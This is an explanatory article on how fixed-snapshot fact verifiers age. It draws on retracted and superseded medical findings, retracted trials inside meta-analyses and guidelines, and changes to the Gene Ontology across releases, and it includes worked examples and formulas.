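# Fixed knowledge verifiers and the persistence of outdated or retracted facts

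## What a fixed knowledge verifier is and how age makes it wrong

A fixed knowledge verifier is a checker or filter that judges statements against a stored set of facts that its owners rarely or never update. These facts, its knowledge base, can be encyclopedia articles, database records, hand-written rules or the answer key to a test. Some automatic fact-checkers work this way, as do some of the alerts that warn hospital doctors about a prescription and some of the scripts that grade language models on trivia questions. Such a verifier is cheap to run, and it is easy to audit because the same statement always gets the same verdict and anyone can look up the entry behind it. But the verdict also stays the same after the facts change, so one that was right when the knowledge base was compiled can then be wrong.

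The verifier splits a text into claims, each small enough to be true or false by itself. It looks up each claim in a snapshot, a copy of the knowledge base as it stood on one date, $t_0$. The snapshot either supports the claim, contradicts it, or contains nothing about it. The verifier then passes or blocks the claim at some later date, $t_1$, without using the state of the world at $t_1$.

Suppose someone had built such a verifier in 1905, with a snapshot that listed Marie Curie's birthplace and her 1903 Nobel Prize in Physics. A text from 1912 states that Curie, born in Warsaw, has won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry. The verifier passes the claim about Warsaw. The snapshot doesn't include the chemistry prize, which Curie won in 1911, so the verifier handles that claim by a rule its builder chose in advance.

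A verifier makes a false block when it rejects or suppresses a true statement, and a false pass when it accepts one that is false or no longer supported. Even a new verifier makes both errors, because entries can be wrong from the start and the splitting can fail. *When Verification Fails* (Liu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) found that language models checking scientific claims tend to test the most prominent part of a claim and neglect the rest. All eight commercial models compared were worse at rejecting a false claim when its prominent part was sound and the fault lay elsewhere. On claims about charts, Gemini 3.0 Flash rejected 87.3% of ordinary false claims but only 60.6% of these. Such a checker could easily miss an outdated job title in a subordinate clause. Age then adds more errors, even if nobody changes the verifier.

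### How stored facts go out of date

A retraction is a journal's formal withdrawal of a published paper because of error or misconduct. *Communication of Retractions, Removals, and Expressions of Concern (CREC)* (2024), a recommended practice from NISO, the US body for information standards, defines the retraction notice as a distinct publication that announces the withdrawal. In principle, a machine can look up this notice, but some publishers give it the same identifier as the paper, and others delete the paper's database record when they should amend it. Schneider, Woods and colleagues (2021), in *Reducing the Inadvertent Spread of Retracted Science*, add that many copies on publishers' and aggregators' sites are not marked as retracted, and that readers keep PDFs they saved before the retraction, which do not update.

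Retraction is also rare. Schneider and colleagues cite a 2018 figure of about 4 in every 10,000 papers. Findings are far more often superseded by later evidence or events, usually without a formal notice. For example, national stroke guidelines used to recommend thigh-length compression stockings to prevent blood clots in the legs. A trial published in 2009 found clots in 10% of patients who wore them and 10.5% of patients who did not, with more adverse events among the wearers. Journals had no reason to withdraw the earlier literature in light of that result.

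*A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* (Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues, 2019) identified 396 such "medical reversals", including the stockings, among 3,017 randomised trials. Of these trials, 1,373 tested new treatments, and roughly one in four of the rest overturned the established practice they tested. Researchers may well choose to test practices they already doubt, so this does not mean that a quarter of medicine is wrong. It does suggest that superseded findings are a much greater threat to a medical knowledge base than retracted ones. For 78 of the 396 reversals, a maintainer would have had no systematic review to consult.

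Some fields do mark replaced documents. The Internet Engineering Task Force publishes its technical standards as numbered documents called RFCs, and the official index labels an old one "Obsoleted by" its successor. The label helps only if it reaches the verifier. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, deleted half the links from a copy of these records and asked language models to check answers that cited replaced documents. Using the titles, dates and abstracts of the old and new documents, Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 23 of the 24 outdated citations whose links were gone. When it also had the damaged record, which listed those documents as in force, it caught one. Claude Opus 4.5 caught 17 without the record and 9 with it. Catches fell even when the record contained only the true statement that it held no replacement, because the models took the gap as assurance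 that the document was current.

Whether a finding is retracted or merely superseded depends partly on editorial policy. In December 2010 *Science* published a paper on a bacterium that supposedly used arsenic in place of phosphorus. Two papers reported failed replications in 2012, but the journal did not retract the original until July 2025, according to Retraction Watch's *After 15 years of controversy, Science retracts ‘arsenic life’ paper* (2025). In 2012 the journal's editors retracted papers only for data manipulation or for problems that authors themselves reported. They now also retract papers whose experiments do not support their key conclusions. Most of the paper's authors objected that disputes over interpretation are a normal part of science. Their objection has some force as a complaint about procedure, because the editors raised the suspected contamination only in a blog post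 and not in the retraction notice. A verifier that relied on retraction notices would have treated the paper as sound for thirteen years after the replications failed. Holden Thorp, the editor in chief, told Retraction Watch that the journal has no plans to review all the other papers that drew published technical criticism.

An entry can also become wrong because the world has changed. An entry naming a country's president, for example, is correct until a new one takes office. *On the difference between updating a knowledge base and revising it* (Katsuno and Mendelzon, 1992) gave the standard form of the distinction between updating, which brings a knowledge base into line with a changed world, and revising, which takes in new information about a world that has stayed the same. The paper showed that the accepted logical rules for revision need drastic changes before they fit updating. A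 knowledge base with dates can keep both presidents' names, because the former president's name is still the correct answer to a question about an earlier year, whereas a fabricated trial result was never good evidence for any year.

News of an election or coup does not by itself update a database entry, and slower changes may not make the news at all. *When Benchmarks Age* (Jiang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) notes that India is now the most populous country, but the answer key of SelfAware, a 2023 test set for language models, still lists China. Models can also miss widely reported events. According to Columbia Journalism Review, *Wired* asked ChatGPT about the US capture of the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro hours after it happened in January 2026, and ChatGPT answered, "That didn't happen". *Wired* attributed the error to the model's knowledge cutoff, the date after which its training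 data contain little or nothing. The model denied the event because it had no information about it, when that was not evidence that the event hadn't happened.

### Claims the snapshot lacks

Builders have two basic policies for missing facts. Under the closed-world rule the verifier blocks whatever the knowledge base does not support. Under the open-world rule it blocks only what the knowledge base contradicts, and treats the rest as undecided. Liu and colleagues write the two rules formally, for a body of evidence $E$ and a claim $c$ with parts $c_1, \dots, c_n$:

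$$\text{closed-world: pass } c \iff \text{for every } c_i \text{ there is some } S_i \subseteq E \text{ with } S_i \models c_i$$

$$\text{open-world: block } c \iff \text{there is some } S \subseteq E \text{ with } S \models \neg c$$

The sign $\models$ means "entails". Under the closed-world rule, the verifier rejects a claim unless its stored facts entail it. Under the open-world rule, it rejects a claim only if those facts entail the claim's negation.

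The usual argument for the open-world rule is that no knowledge base is ever complete. *Machine Knowledge* (2020), a survey of how people build and maintain knowledge bases, gives the example of one that holds 500 songs by Bob Dylan. It still cannot settle whether Dylan wrote the anthem of Vanuatu, so the proper answer is "don't know". A filter, however, has to do something with the text. Liu and colleagues' open-world rule accepts undecided claims by default. A more cautious builder could send them to a person, but reviewing them would take that person's time.

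A sensible middle course is to apply the closed-world rule only where the records are complete. *ClosureBench* (Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi, 2026) gives the example of software that has passed its tests but whose file contains nothing about approval for release. This means the software is unapproved only if the list of approvals is complete; otherwise, its status is unknown. A complete list can also become incomplete with age, as when a manager signs another approval the day after the list was made.

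Even under the open-world rule, a snapshot can contradict a fact that became true after it was taken. Most knowledge bases store positive statements and very few denials, so builders add an assumption to get contradictions out of them. The survey *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (2023) describes a common one, which is that once the base lists at least one value for a given subject and relation, no other values exist. An open-world filter built this way blocks true new values where it already holds an old one. The assumption is safe for birthplaces. It holds for a country's president on any given day but fails over the years, when the stored name contradicts the successor's. It is wrong for prizes, because a person can win more than one, and the 1905 snapshot, which lists a single prize for Curie, would contradict her second.

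### A worked example with 1,000 claims

In a hypothetical batch of 1,000 claims that reach a filter at $t_1$, 770 are true and 230 are false or no longer supported.

| Claims | Status at $t_1$ | Snapshot from $t_0$ | Closed-world filter | Open-world filter |
|---:|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | true | supports | pass | pass |
| 30 | withdrawn since $t_0$ | supports | **false pass** | **false pass** |
| 20 | true | contradicts | **false block** | **false block** |
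| 50 | true | has nothing | **false block** | pass |
| 120 | false | contradicts | block | block |
| 80 | false | has nothing | block | **false pass** |

The closed-world filter passes 730 claims, 30 of them bad, and blocks 270, 70 of them true. The open-world filter passes 860, 110 of them bad, and blocks 140, 20 of them true. In total, the closed-world filter makes 100 errors and the open-world filter makes 130.

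Both filters make the same fifty errors on the 30 withdrawn claims and the 20 true claims that the snapshot contradicts. If the snapshot was right about all fifty at $t_0$, these errors are due entirely to its age. The filters differ only on the 130 claims missing from the snapshot. The closed-world filter blocks them all, including 50 that are true, while the open-world filter passes them all, including 80 that are false. The open-world filter therefore makes fewer errors only when more than half of the missing claims are true. That proportion can shift with time, because an old snapshot doesn't include later discoveries and events. If the batch also contained 60 true claims about recent events, all missing from the snapshot, the closed-world filter would make 160 errors and the open-world filter would still make 130.

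Real checkers show the same tradeoff between errors. When Liu and colleagues instructed Gemini 3.0 Flash to apply rules that ranged from permissive to strict, its results moved along a single curve, with fewer false acceptances accompanied by more false rejections. Its ability to tell good claims from bad stayed about the same.

### Why a test at the start cannot show ageing

A team would want to test one of these filters before using it, and the natural test set consists of claims with a clear answer on record. In the example, these are the 700 true claims that the snapshot supports and the 120 false ones that it contradicts. Both filters pass all 700 and block all 120, so both score 820 out of 820. Yet on the full thousand claims, they disagree on 130 and each makes at least 100 mistakes.

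A wider selection would not have helped either. If the team had included the 30 claims that were later withdrawn, it would have marked them true, because at $t_0$ everyone had reason to believe them. It would have marked the 20 that the snapshot contradicts as false. The score would then have been 870 out of 870. Running the same test five years later would give the same result, because the filter, the snapshot and the answer key have not changed. Claims that the snapshot lacks would distinguish the two filters, but at $t_0$ they measure how incomplete the knowledge base is, not how fast it ages. The team could test an older snapshot against today's facts to learn how quickly that one decayed, but no test at $t_0$ can show which of today's entries will expire. Ageing shows up only when someone labels claims afresh at $t_1$ and includes facts that have changed.

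*ClosureBench* shows how much easy items can inflate an overall score. In 128 of its 320 scenarios, the records contain the answer or an explicit denial of it, so the verdict is the same whichever rule applies. In the other 192, the rule can change the verdict. One fixed baseline scored 90% overall but got none of those 192 right under all three versions of the rule (open, closed, and closed only for complete records). Among the language models, Mistral Medium 3.5 scored 95.59% overall and 78.47% on those 192 scenarios, while Llama 4 Scout scored 71.18% and 18.23%.

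A good score at launch shows little about how a verifier will age, so the evidence has to come from verifiers and bodies of knowledge that have been in use for years. The first of three questions for each case is how long expired facts stayed in use, counting from the retraction, the better evidence or the event that ended their validity.

A system can check for outdated facts if it has a retraction list or expiry dates. *EA-Graph* (2026), a memory design for programs that write code, goes further. It grades the evidence for each fact, records separately whether the fact's source has changed, and does not answer from the fact if it has. A plain snapshot has no record of source changes, so a fact that expired years ago looks the same as one that still holds.

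Whether the system blocked correct new claims is the hardest of the three questions to answer, because a wrong statement that passes the filter appears in print, where a critic can find it, while a suppressed claim may leave no public trace.

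## Retracted papers in citations, meta-analyses and treatment guidelines

A retraction notice has a date, so anyone can measure how long a result stayed in use after its journal withdrew it. In December 2005, the journal *Chest* published a clinical trial by Wataru Matsuyama and colleagues on people with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lasting narrowing of the airways. According to the paper, a diet rich in omega-3 fatty acids reduced the patients' inflammation and improved their exercise capacity. *Chest* retracted the paper in October 2008 because Matsuyama's university had determined that he falsified data.

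Eleven years later, researchers were still citing the trial as evidence for the diet. The information scientist Jodi Schneider and her team collected 148 publications from 2006 to 2019 that cited it, according to the University of Illinois News Bureau's *Retracted scientific paper persists in new citations, study finds*. The team could read the passage around the citation in 112 of those that appeared after the retraction, and 107 of these (96%) did not mention that the trial had been retracted. Three of the other five had authors from Schneider's own team. Some of the 107 cited the trial only in passing, but 44 described its methods or results.

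Citations to the paper in Web of Science rose from 7 in the two years before the retraction to 14 in the two years after it. The paper was less than three years old at the time, when citations often still rise. It also looked like the first randomised trial on a little-studied question, so an author who wanted evidence on omega-3 and COPD had little else to cite.

The retraction notice was also hard to find. In 2020 the team looked the paper up on 12 digital platforms, and none of the full-text copies showed that it had been retracted. On ScienceDirect, which is owned by the notice's publisher, the notice appeared 82nd of 194 results in a search for the paper's title.

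Schneider's team then looked at the 2,542 publications that cited papers citing the trial. It read 152 of these, chosen because they cited recent papers that had described the trial without mentioning its retraction. Twenty-three seemed to repeat something from Matsuyama's trial, and 18 of those took it from the same review article. For example, a 2018 laboratory study of dust-damaged lungs cited the review for the statement that omega-3 may help in inflammatory lung diseases, including COPD. The review's only evidence on inflammation in COPD was, in effect, the falsified trial. Checking for the review in a list of retractions would not have revealed this problem.

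### How long authors go on citing retracted papers

Hsiao and Schneider (2022), in *Continued use of retracted papers*, looked for the same pattern across PubMed, the US government's index of biomedical literature. They took the 7,813 papers listed as retracted as of August 2020 and extracted the sentences that cited them from about two million open-access articles. Of these sentences, 13,252 came from articles published after the calendar year of the retraction, which gave most authors time to learn of it. Hsiao and Schneider searched each sentence and its neighbours for words such as "retracted" or "withdrawn", searched the reference lists for the retraction notice, and read every hit. Only 722 of the citations, 5.4%, acknowledged the retraction. The search could miss acknowledgements in unusual words, but not often enough to change the overall result.

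Authors also went on citing the papers in much the same sections of their articles. Before a retraction, 24% of the citations were in introductions and 28% in discussions or conclusions; afterwards the shares were 30% and 31%. Hsiao and Schneider infer that authors cited the papers for much the same purposes as before. Position is only a rough guide to purpose, since authors can praise a paper or warn against it in the same section, but so few acknowledged the retractions that there cannot have been many warnings.

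Publicity affects how often citing papers acknowledge a retraction. The best-known retracted paper in medicine is probably Andrew Wakefield's 1998 article in *The Lancet*, which suggested a link between a childhood vaccine and autism. Hsiao and Schneider cite a study which found that 72% of citations to the article from 2011 to 2018 documented its retraction.

Old retracted papers eventually stop being cited. Hsiao and Schneider counted a paper as active in a given year if anyone cited it in that year or later. Among papers retracted before 2014, about half or fewer were still active in 2018. The retractions may have had little to do with this. Between 2013 and 2020, the active share of retracted papers fell from 80% to 25%, while the share for other papers of the same age and with the same citation counts fell from 60% to 26%. Both declines are partly an artefact, because the data ended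 in 2020 and a paper next cited in 2021 counted as inactive.

A better test compares each retracted paper with similar ones before and after the notice. Mohasel Arjomandi (2026), in *Do links to retracted papers predict future retractions?*, did this for 11,788 biomedical papers retracted from 2000 to 2021, each matched to a paper from the same journal and year. Before retraction, the retracted papers received about 1.3 times as many citations as their matches. The ratio fell to 0.66 in the first year after retraction and 0.47 in the second. On this measure, retraction reduces citations by well over half, but each retracted paper still received about two citations in the second year. *Are Widely Known Findings Easier to Retract?* (2025) found that citations fell more for papers that had more of them before retraction.

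Retraction Watch's *Black marks on published papers don’t change citation rates, new study finds* describes a 2026 preprint by four researchers that found no such drop among 172 clinical trial papers by Zatollah Asemi, an Iranian nutrition researcher. Journals had retracted 23 of the papers, put milder notices on 79 and left 70 unmarked. Citations peaked 45 to 65 months after publication and then declined at similar rates, whether or not a paper carried a notice. But the notices came an average of five years after publication, when citations were at or near their peak and would soon have fallen anyway. With only 23 retractions, all from one author, the preprint is better evidence that late notices achieve little than it is against the general decline.

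Thornhill (2026), in *Retracted, but still cited*, counted 979,533 citations to 46,425 retracted papers. About a third of the citations (323,756) came after the retraction. Half of these appeared more than 614 days after the notice, and a quarter more than four years after it. The longest gap was almost 51 years. Publication delays explain some of the early ones, because a manuscript can spend months with a journal before it appears, but they do not explain citations made more than four years later.

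Most retracted papers receive few late citations, and a minority receive most of them. In Thornhill's count, two thirds of the papers had five or fewer. Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, drew a random sample of 397 retracted papers and found that other works had cited 212 of them (53%) at least a year after retraction. One of these papers received 637 of the 2,210 late citations. In one extreme case, a 2005 *Science* article on visfatin, a protein said to mimic insulin, had 232 citations before its retraction in 2007 and 1,340 afterwards, according to a list Retraction Watch compiled in November 2025.

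Mohasel Arjomandi found that only about 0.5% of biomedical papers from 2000 to 2023 cited a paper in a year after its retraction, so a knowledge base of randomly chosen papers would contain few such cases. However, medical knowledge bases favour summaries of the evidence, and a single trial can strongly influence a summary.

### Retracted trials inside meta-analyses

In a systematic review, researchers search for every study on a question and assess what they find. Many reviews include meta-analyses, which combine the numbers from several trials into one estimate. A meta-analysis that includes a retracted trial uses the trial's data in that estimate as well as citing it.

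In the VITALITY project, reported in *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem*, Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025) measured how much retracted trials affect meta-analyses. They screened the 82,398 citations to 1,330 retracted randomised trials in the Retraction Watch database and found 847 systematic reviews that had pooled at least one of the trials. Sixty student volunteers, who had each reached 90% accuracy in two rounds of training, extracted the data behind the affected meta-analyses.

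The researchers first recalculated each meta-analysis with all its original trials and its original statistical method, and accepted the result only if it matched the published one to within about 0.01. The results matched for 3,902 of 4,095 meta-analyses. The researchers then removed the retracted trials and ran the same calculation again. Because the first calculation had reproduced the published result, any difference in the second came from removing the trials rather than from a copying mistake or a change of method.

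| Change after removing the retracted trials | Share of meta-analyses |
|---|---:|
| Direction of the effect | 8.4% |
| Statistical significance | 16.0% |
| Direction or significance | 20.6% |
| Direction and significance | 3.9% |
| Size of the effect, by more than half | 15.7% |

A change of direction means the estimate moved from favouring one treatment to favouring the other. A change of significance means it crossed the usual threshold for ruling out chance, in either direction. The percentages are statistical estimates that allow for overlap, since one trial can appear in many meta-analyses and one review can contain several meta-analyses. In 205 of the 4,095 meta-analyses, journals had retracted every trial, so there were no trials left to pool.

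### Why small meta-analyses suffer most

The usual way to combine trials is to weight each by the inverse of its variance, so that precise trials count for more. If trial $i$ reports an effect $\theta_i$ with standard error $s_i$, then

$$w_i = \frac{1}{s_i^2}, \qquad \hat\theta = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,\theta_i}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad \mathrm{SE}(\hat\theta) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\sum_i w_i}}$$

This example uses three invented trials of a drug meant to prevent heart attacks. Each trial's result is the logarithm of an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a heart attack with and without the drug. A negative number means fewer heart attacks with the drug, and zero means no effect.

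| Trial | Log odds ratio | Standard error | Weight | Weight × log odds ratio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | −0.10 | 0.15 | 44.4 | −4.4 |
| B | −0.15 | 0.20 | 25.0 | −3.8 |
| C | −0.80 | 0.20 | 25.0 | −20.0 |
| Total | | | 94.4 | −28.2 |

The pooled effect is −28.2 divided by 94.4, or about −0.30, with a standard error of about 0.10. It is therefore about 2.9 standard errors below zero ($z \approx -2.9$), beyond the conventional threshold of 1.96. A reviewer would report that the drug lowers the odds of a heart attack by about 26% and that chance is an unlikely explanation.

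Suppose that a journal retracts trial C. The patient outcomes in trials A and B are unchanged, but those two trials have a total weight of 69.4 and a weighted sum of −8.2, so the pooled effect shrinks to −0.12. With a standard error of 0.12, $z$ is about −1.0. The drug might do anything from lowering the odds by 30% to raising them by 12%, and a careful reviewer would write that the trials do not show a benefit.

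The amount by which one trial moves the result is its share of the total weight times its distance from the other trials' average:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{with C}} - \hat\theta_{\text{without C}} = \frac{w_C}{\sum_i w_i}\,\bigl(\theta_C - \hat\theta_{\text{without C}}\bigr)$$

Trial C has 26% of the weight and lies 0.68 below the average of A and B, so it moves the estimate by 0.18. It would move the estimate much less in a meta-analysis of 20 trials. If the other 19 each reported −0.12 with a standard error of 0.20, trial C would have 5% of the weight and shift the estimate by 0.03, from −0.12 to −0.15. The pooled estimate would be significant with or without trial C ($z$ of −3.4 and −2.6, respectively).

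This arithmetic assumes that all the trials estimate one true effect. A random-effects model, the common alternative, lets the effect vary between trials and gives a less certain estimate when they disagree. A standard version gives −0.34 for A, B and C, with a $z$ of about −1.6, which is not significant even before the retraction. The choice of method can therefore determine whether a retraction changes the conclusion, so the VITALITY team had to keep each review's own method.

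Results from real meta-analyses match the formula. Xu and colleagues found that the odds of a change in direction were 2.6 times as high with 10 studies as with 20 or more. The typical affected meta-analysis contained one retracted trial, and the median share of retracted trials was one sixth. Results on side effects changed direction more often than results on benefits (11.6% against 8.0%). Side effects are rarer and fewer trials report them, so estimates of them are less stable.

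The instability also limits what VITALITY can prove, because removing any trial from a small meta-analysis can change the result. Removing retracted trials changed statistical significance in 15.7% of meta-analyses when the retractions were for data problems and in 16.0% when they were for other reasons. These changes show how much the reviews depended on the trials, but do not by themselves show that the trials' results were false.

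### From reviews to guidelines

Of the 847 reviews, 324 (38%) appeared after a journal had retracted at least one of their trials. A search before publication could have caught these. The other 523 contained no retracted trials when they were published and became outdated only when a later retraction affected them. Half of the retractions in the study came more than 21 months after the trial's publication, and a quarter came more than seven years after it.

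Reviews that cite retracted papers are rarely corrected. *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* (Mo, Arora and colleagues, 2026) reports that 5% of reviews were corrected after a retraction. The figure comes from a randomised trial in which Alison Avenell and colleagues alerted authors that they had cited retracted research, in some cases contacting co-authors or editors too. If alerted authors seldom publish a correction, ignorance of the retraction cannot be the only obstacle. Revising a published review takes work, and it is unclear who benefits. Avenell's group also examined how 27 retracted trial reports affected the publications that cited them, including 70 systematic reviews, according to The Publication Plan's *Retracted papers* (2023).

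Regularly updating reviews helps up to a point. Cochrane, an international network that publishes systematic reviews and updates many of them, produced about one in six of the affected meta-analyses. Xu and colleagues noticed that some updated Cochrane reviews had dropped their old retracted trials, but journals later retracted other trials in those reviews.

To trace the effect on medical practice, the VITALITY team selected the 218 meta-analyses whose implied conclusions had changed most. In these, removing the retracted trials reversed the direction of the effect, and the result either changed in statistical significance or remained significant. The meta-analyses came from 68 reviews, and 157 guideline documents had used evidence from those reviews. More than half of the documents appeared after 2018, and most came from academic or medical associations.

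The total of 157 is not a count of wrong recommendations. One of the 68 reviews compared drugs for nausea after surgery. Across its 19 trials comparing droperidol with granisetron, patients on droperidol had 36% more nausea. After the retractions, only three of those trials remained, and the difference was no longer significant. A 2014 American guideline drew on the review but did not use this result. It called the safety of such drugs "well established", partly on the basis of published meta-analyses. Journals have retracted all eight trials that the review pooled for dizziness after droperidol.

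*Integrity and trust in anesthesiology research* reports that the anaesthetist Yoshitaka Fujii fabricated data in more than 160 papers on nausea after surgery over two decades, and that the discovery led to revised guidelines around the world. A single retracted trial by a little-known author does not attract as much attention.

A retracted trial can also hide a difference between treatments. A 2014 review compared letrozole with clomiphene, two drugs that stimulate ovulation. Across four trials, letrozole produced 0.40 fewer mature follicles on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Without the one retracted trial, it produced 0.20 more, which was statistically significant. In 2019 the Canadian Fertility and Andrology Society cited the review in a guideline. It advised against offering drugs of letrozole's type alone to couples with unexplained infertility, because they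 brought no benefit over clomiphene. The advice may still be right, since slightly more follicles do not necessarily lead to more healthy births. But a verifier that relied on the guideline could easily block the claim, supported by the remaining trials, that letrozole produces slightly more follicles.

### What a verifier can see

Suppose a verifier's knowledge base includes the fertility guideline, and the verifier's owners check every source against a list of retractions. They find nothing, because the guideline has not been retracted. Checking the 2014 review as well would also find nothing, since VITALITY excluded retracted reviews. The retracted trial is one step beyond the review, and appears in neither the knowledge base nor the guideline's advice. The check would miss it even if all retraction lists were complete and consistent. An encyclopedia article or chatbot answer that draws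 on the guideline would be one step further from the trial.

The owners could find the trial only if they kept its provenance, the record of which source a stored fact came from and which other facts people derived from it. Here they would need a list of the trials included in every review that each guideline relies on. Xu and colleagues warn that they may have missed reviews because some list their included studies only in supplementary files.

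Even a complete record of a stored conclusion's sources would not show whether the conclusion still holds after a retraction. Removing the retracted trials changed neither the direction nor the significance of about 79% of affected meta-analyses. A verifier that rejected every conclusion based partly on a retracted trial would therefore discard almost four unchanged conclusions for each one that had changed. To avoid this, its owners would have to rerun the calculations without the retracted trials, as the VITALITY team did with the help of 60 volunteers.

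### Incidental citations and findings that survive

Most citations to retracted papers may be incidental. In the Matsuyama case, 63 of the 107 publications that cited the trial without mentioning its retraction also left out its methods and results. Other publications cite a retracted paper for good reason. Of the 722 citations Hsiao and Schneider read that acknowledged a retraction, 35 explained why a researcher had excluded the paper from an analysis, and 62 used it as an example of problematic science. Citation totals count these together with careless citations. Wakefield's paper, for example, has 1,115 citations since its retraction, many of them in articles that warn against it.

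Few researchers have read enough citations to say how many rely on a retracted result. Gracia tried with a small sample and confirmed 24 citations. None mentioned the retraction, and 15 relied on the retracted paper's results. Because too many of the readings failed a check, Gracia reports the 15 only as individual cases, not as an estimate.

The sceptic's reply is weaker against VITALITY, which counted only trials whose data had been used in a calculation. However, most of the retracted trials (1,018 of 1,330) were in none of the meta-analyses that the team found.

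A retracted finding is not necessarily false. Stade and Williams point out in *Retraction without Traction* that a paper retracted for missing ethics approval might still report valid findings, while one with fabricated data does not. Journals also retract papers for plagiarism, and a plagiarised result may be correct in the original. If researchers publish the same trial twice, both reports can be accurate, but a meta-analysis that includes both will count the same patients twice.

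The 2013 report of PREDIMED, a large Spanish trial of the Mediterranean diet, is the fourth most cited retracted paper on Retraction Watch's list. The *New England Journal of Medicine* retracted it in 2018 because of faults in how researchers had assigned participants to diets, and published a corrected analysis that reached much the same main result. A verifier that treated every claim in the original report as false would block statements that the corrected analysis supports.

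A retraction should remove a paper from the evidence without adding a denial of its claims. If other sources support a claim, the verifier can still pass it. If the paper was the only support, the knowledge base has nothing left on the claim, and the verifier follows its builder's rule for missing facts. For the Matsuyama trial, a closed-world filter would then block the statement that omega-3 reduces inflammation in COPD, and an open-world filter would let it through. Neither result would show whether the statement is true, and as of 2020 no one had published another high-quality trial that tested it.

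Both replies suggest that counts of retracted papers overstate the damage, but incomplete retraction has the opposite effect. *Retracted Randomized Clinical Trials From Superretractors and Top-Cited Scientists With Multiple Retractions* notes that journals have retracted only a fraction of the papers that meet the guidelines for retraction. Mo and colleagues report that when editors of *Anaesthesia* examined patient-level data from 153 trials submitted between 2017 and 2020, they found false data in 44%. That figure overstates the rate among all submissions if the editors asked for data mainly when they were suspicious, but it still shows that a journal can receive many trials with false data.

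Reviewers can look for such trials without waiting for a journal to act. Mo and colleagues describe a Cochrane review of ivermectin, an antiparasitic drug that some doctors promoted against COVID-19. The reviewers checked every candidate trial for retraction, advance registration, ethics approval and plausible results. They excluded more than 40% of the candidates, which changed the review's conclusions. The remaining trials showed no clear effect on deaths.

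## Gene function databases with old releases and copied errors

In gene and protein databases, software copies a finding about one protein to similar proteins, and from those to others. An entry can therefore be many more steps from the original evidence than a treatment guideline, which is usually two or three steps from the trials that support it. Some tools that biologists use to interpret experiments also run on saved copies of these databases that are years out of date.

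### How the Gene Ontology describes genes

An ontology is a controlled vocabulary of concepts and the relations between them, which people use to label data. The Gene Ontology is the most widely used one for genes. Its concepts, called terms, cover the processes a gene takes part in, the molecular job of the protein it encodes, and where in the cell that protein works. By 2018 it had more than 40,000 terms (Jacobson, Sedeño-Cortés and Pavlidis, 2018, *Monitoring changes in the Gene Ontology*).

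Relations connect specific terms to general ones. For example, "protein tyrosine kinase" is a kind of "protein kinase", so any gene assigned the first term also has the second. An annotation is a database entry that assigns one of these terms to a gene or protein. Its evidence code records the grounds for the assignment, which may be an experiment, a curator's judgement or an automatic prediction that no curator has checked. *Interpretation of biological experiments changes with evolution of the Gene Ontology* (Tomczak, Mortensen and colleagues, 2018) reports that 57% of the annotations of human genes in January 2015 were automatic predictions.

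Curators and software continually revise annotations. In 2007 and 2008 the Gene Ontology repeatedly gained and lost an automatic annotation that linked ACTC1, a gene for a heart muscle protein, to apoptosis, a form of cell death. In June 2008 an annotation reviewed by a curator replaced it and lasted until December 2017. A copy of the database saved in 2010 would still contain that annotation. Huntley, Sawford and colleagues (2014) warn in *Understanding how and why the Gene Ontology and its annotations evolve* that such changes can affect analyses of the data but sometimes go unnoticed.

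### Looking for a pattern in a list of genes

Researchers use the Gene Ontology mainly for enrichment analysis. An experiment might show that several hundred genes are unusually active or inactive in people with a disease. The names of the genes don't explain much, so the researcher uses software to check whether any Gene Ontology term applies to more of these genes than would be expected by chance.

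Suppose that the background contains $N$ genes, of which $K$ carry a given term. The researcher's list contains $n$ genes, of which $k$ carry it. If the list were a random draw from the background, the probability of finding at least $k$ labelled genes would be

$$P(X \ge k) = \sum_{x=k}^{\min(K,n)} \frac{\binom{K}{x}\binom{N-K}{n-x}}{\binom{N}{n}}$$

If 200 of 20,000 genes carry a term, a random list of 100 genes would include one of them on average. A list with five would be surprising, since the probability of five or more is about 0.003 under the hypergeometric test. The software repeats the test for thousands of terms and tightens the significance threshold to allow for the number of tests.

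This formula treats a gene without the label as unrelated to the process. The test therefore applies a kind of closed-world rule, in which a missing annotation is evidence against the term. In 2015, about a third of human protein-coding genes had no annotations other than automatic ones. A term that curators have not yet created can't appear in the results, however strong the data are.

### The same gene lists with eleven years of releases

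Tomczak and colleagues measured how much the age of the database affects the results. They took gene lists from 104 analyses of 92 diseases, based on more than 23,000 human samples, and ran the test on every list with each year's release from 2004 to 2015. Because the lists stayed the same, any change in the results came from the database.

| | 2004 | 2015 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Terms | 16,139 | 40,810 |
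| Relations between terms | 21,998 | 78,078 |
| Annotations of human genes, without automatic ones | 19,616 | 109,162 |
| Protein-coding genes with at least one such annotation | 32% | 65% |

To compare the results from an old release with those from March 2015, the team used the Jaccard index. It divides the number of terms that appear in both sets of results, $A$ and $B$, by the number that appear in either:

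$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The score ranges from 0, when the two sets have nothing in common, to 1, when they are identical. When the team changed only the ontology and kept the January 2015 annotations, the median score was 0.27 with the 2004 version and rose steadily with later versions. When the team changed only the annotations, the median was between 0.04 and 0.1 for every release up to 2010.

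These low scores do not show that the old results were wrong, because results that are correct but incomplete can also score low. The influenza list produced four significant terms with the 2004 release and 112 with the 2015 release. Even if all four had been among the 112, the Jaccard index would have been 4/112, or about 0.04.

Jacobson and colleagues addressed this by comparing the scores with those of unrelated gene lists. They took 2,573 lists from published studies and analysed each with the release closest to its publication date and again with the January 2018 release. The average number of significant terms rose from 21 to 110. For 53% of the lists, the old and new results resembled each other more closely than 95% of unrelated pairs did. This share was 71% for lists up to 10 years old, 55% for lists 10 to 12 years old and 38% for lists 12 to 16 years old.

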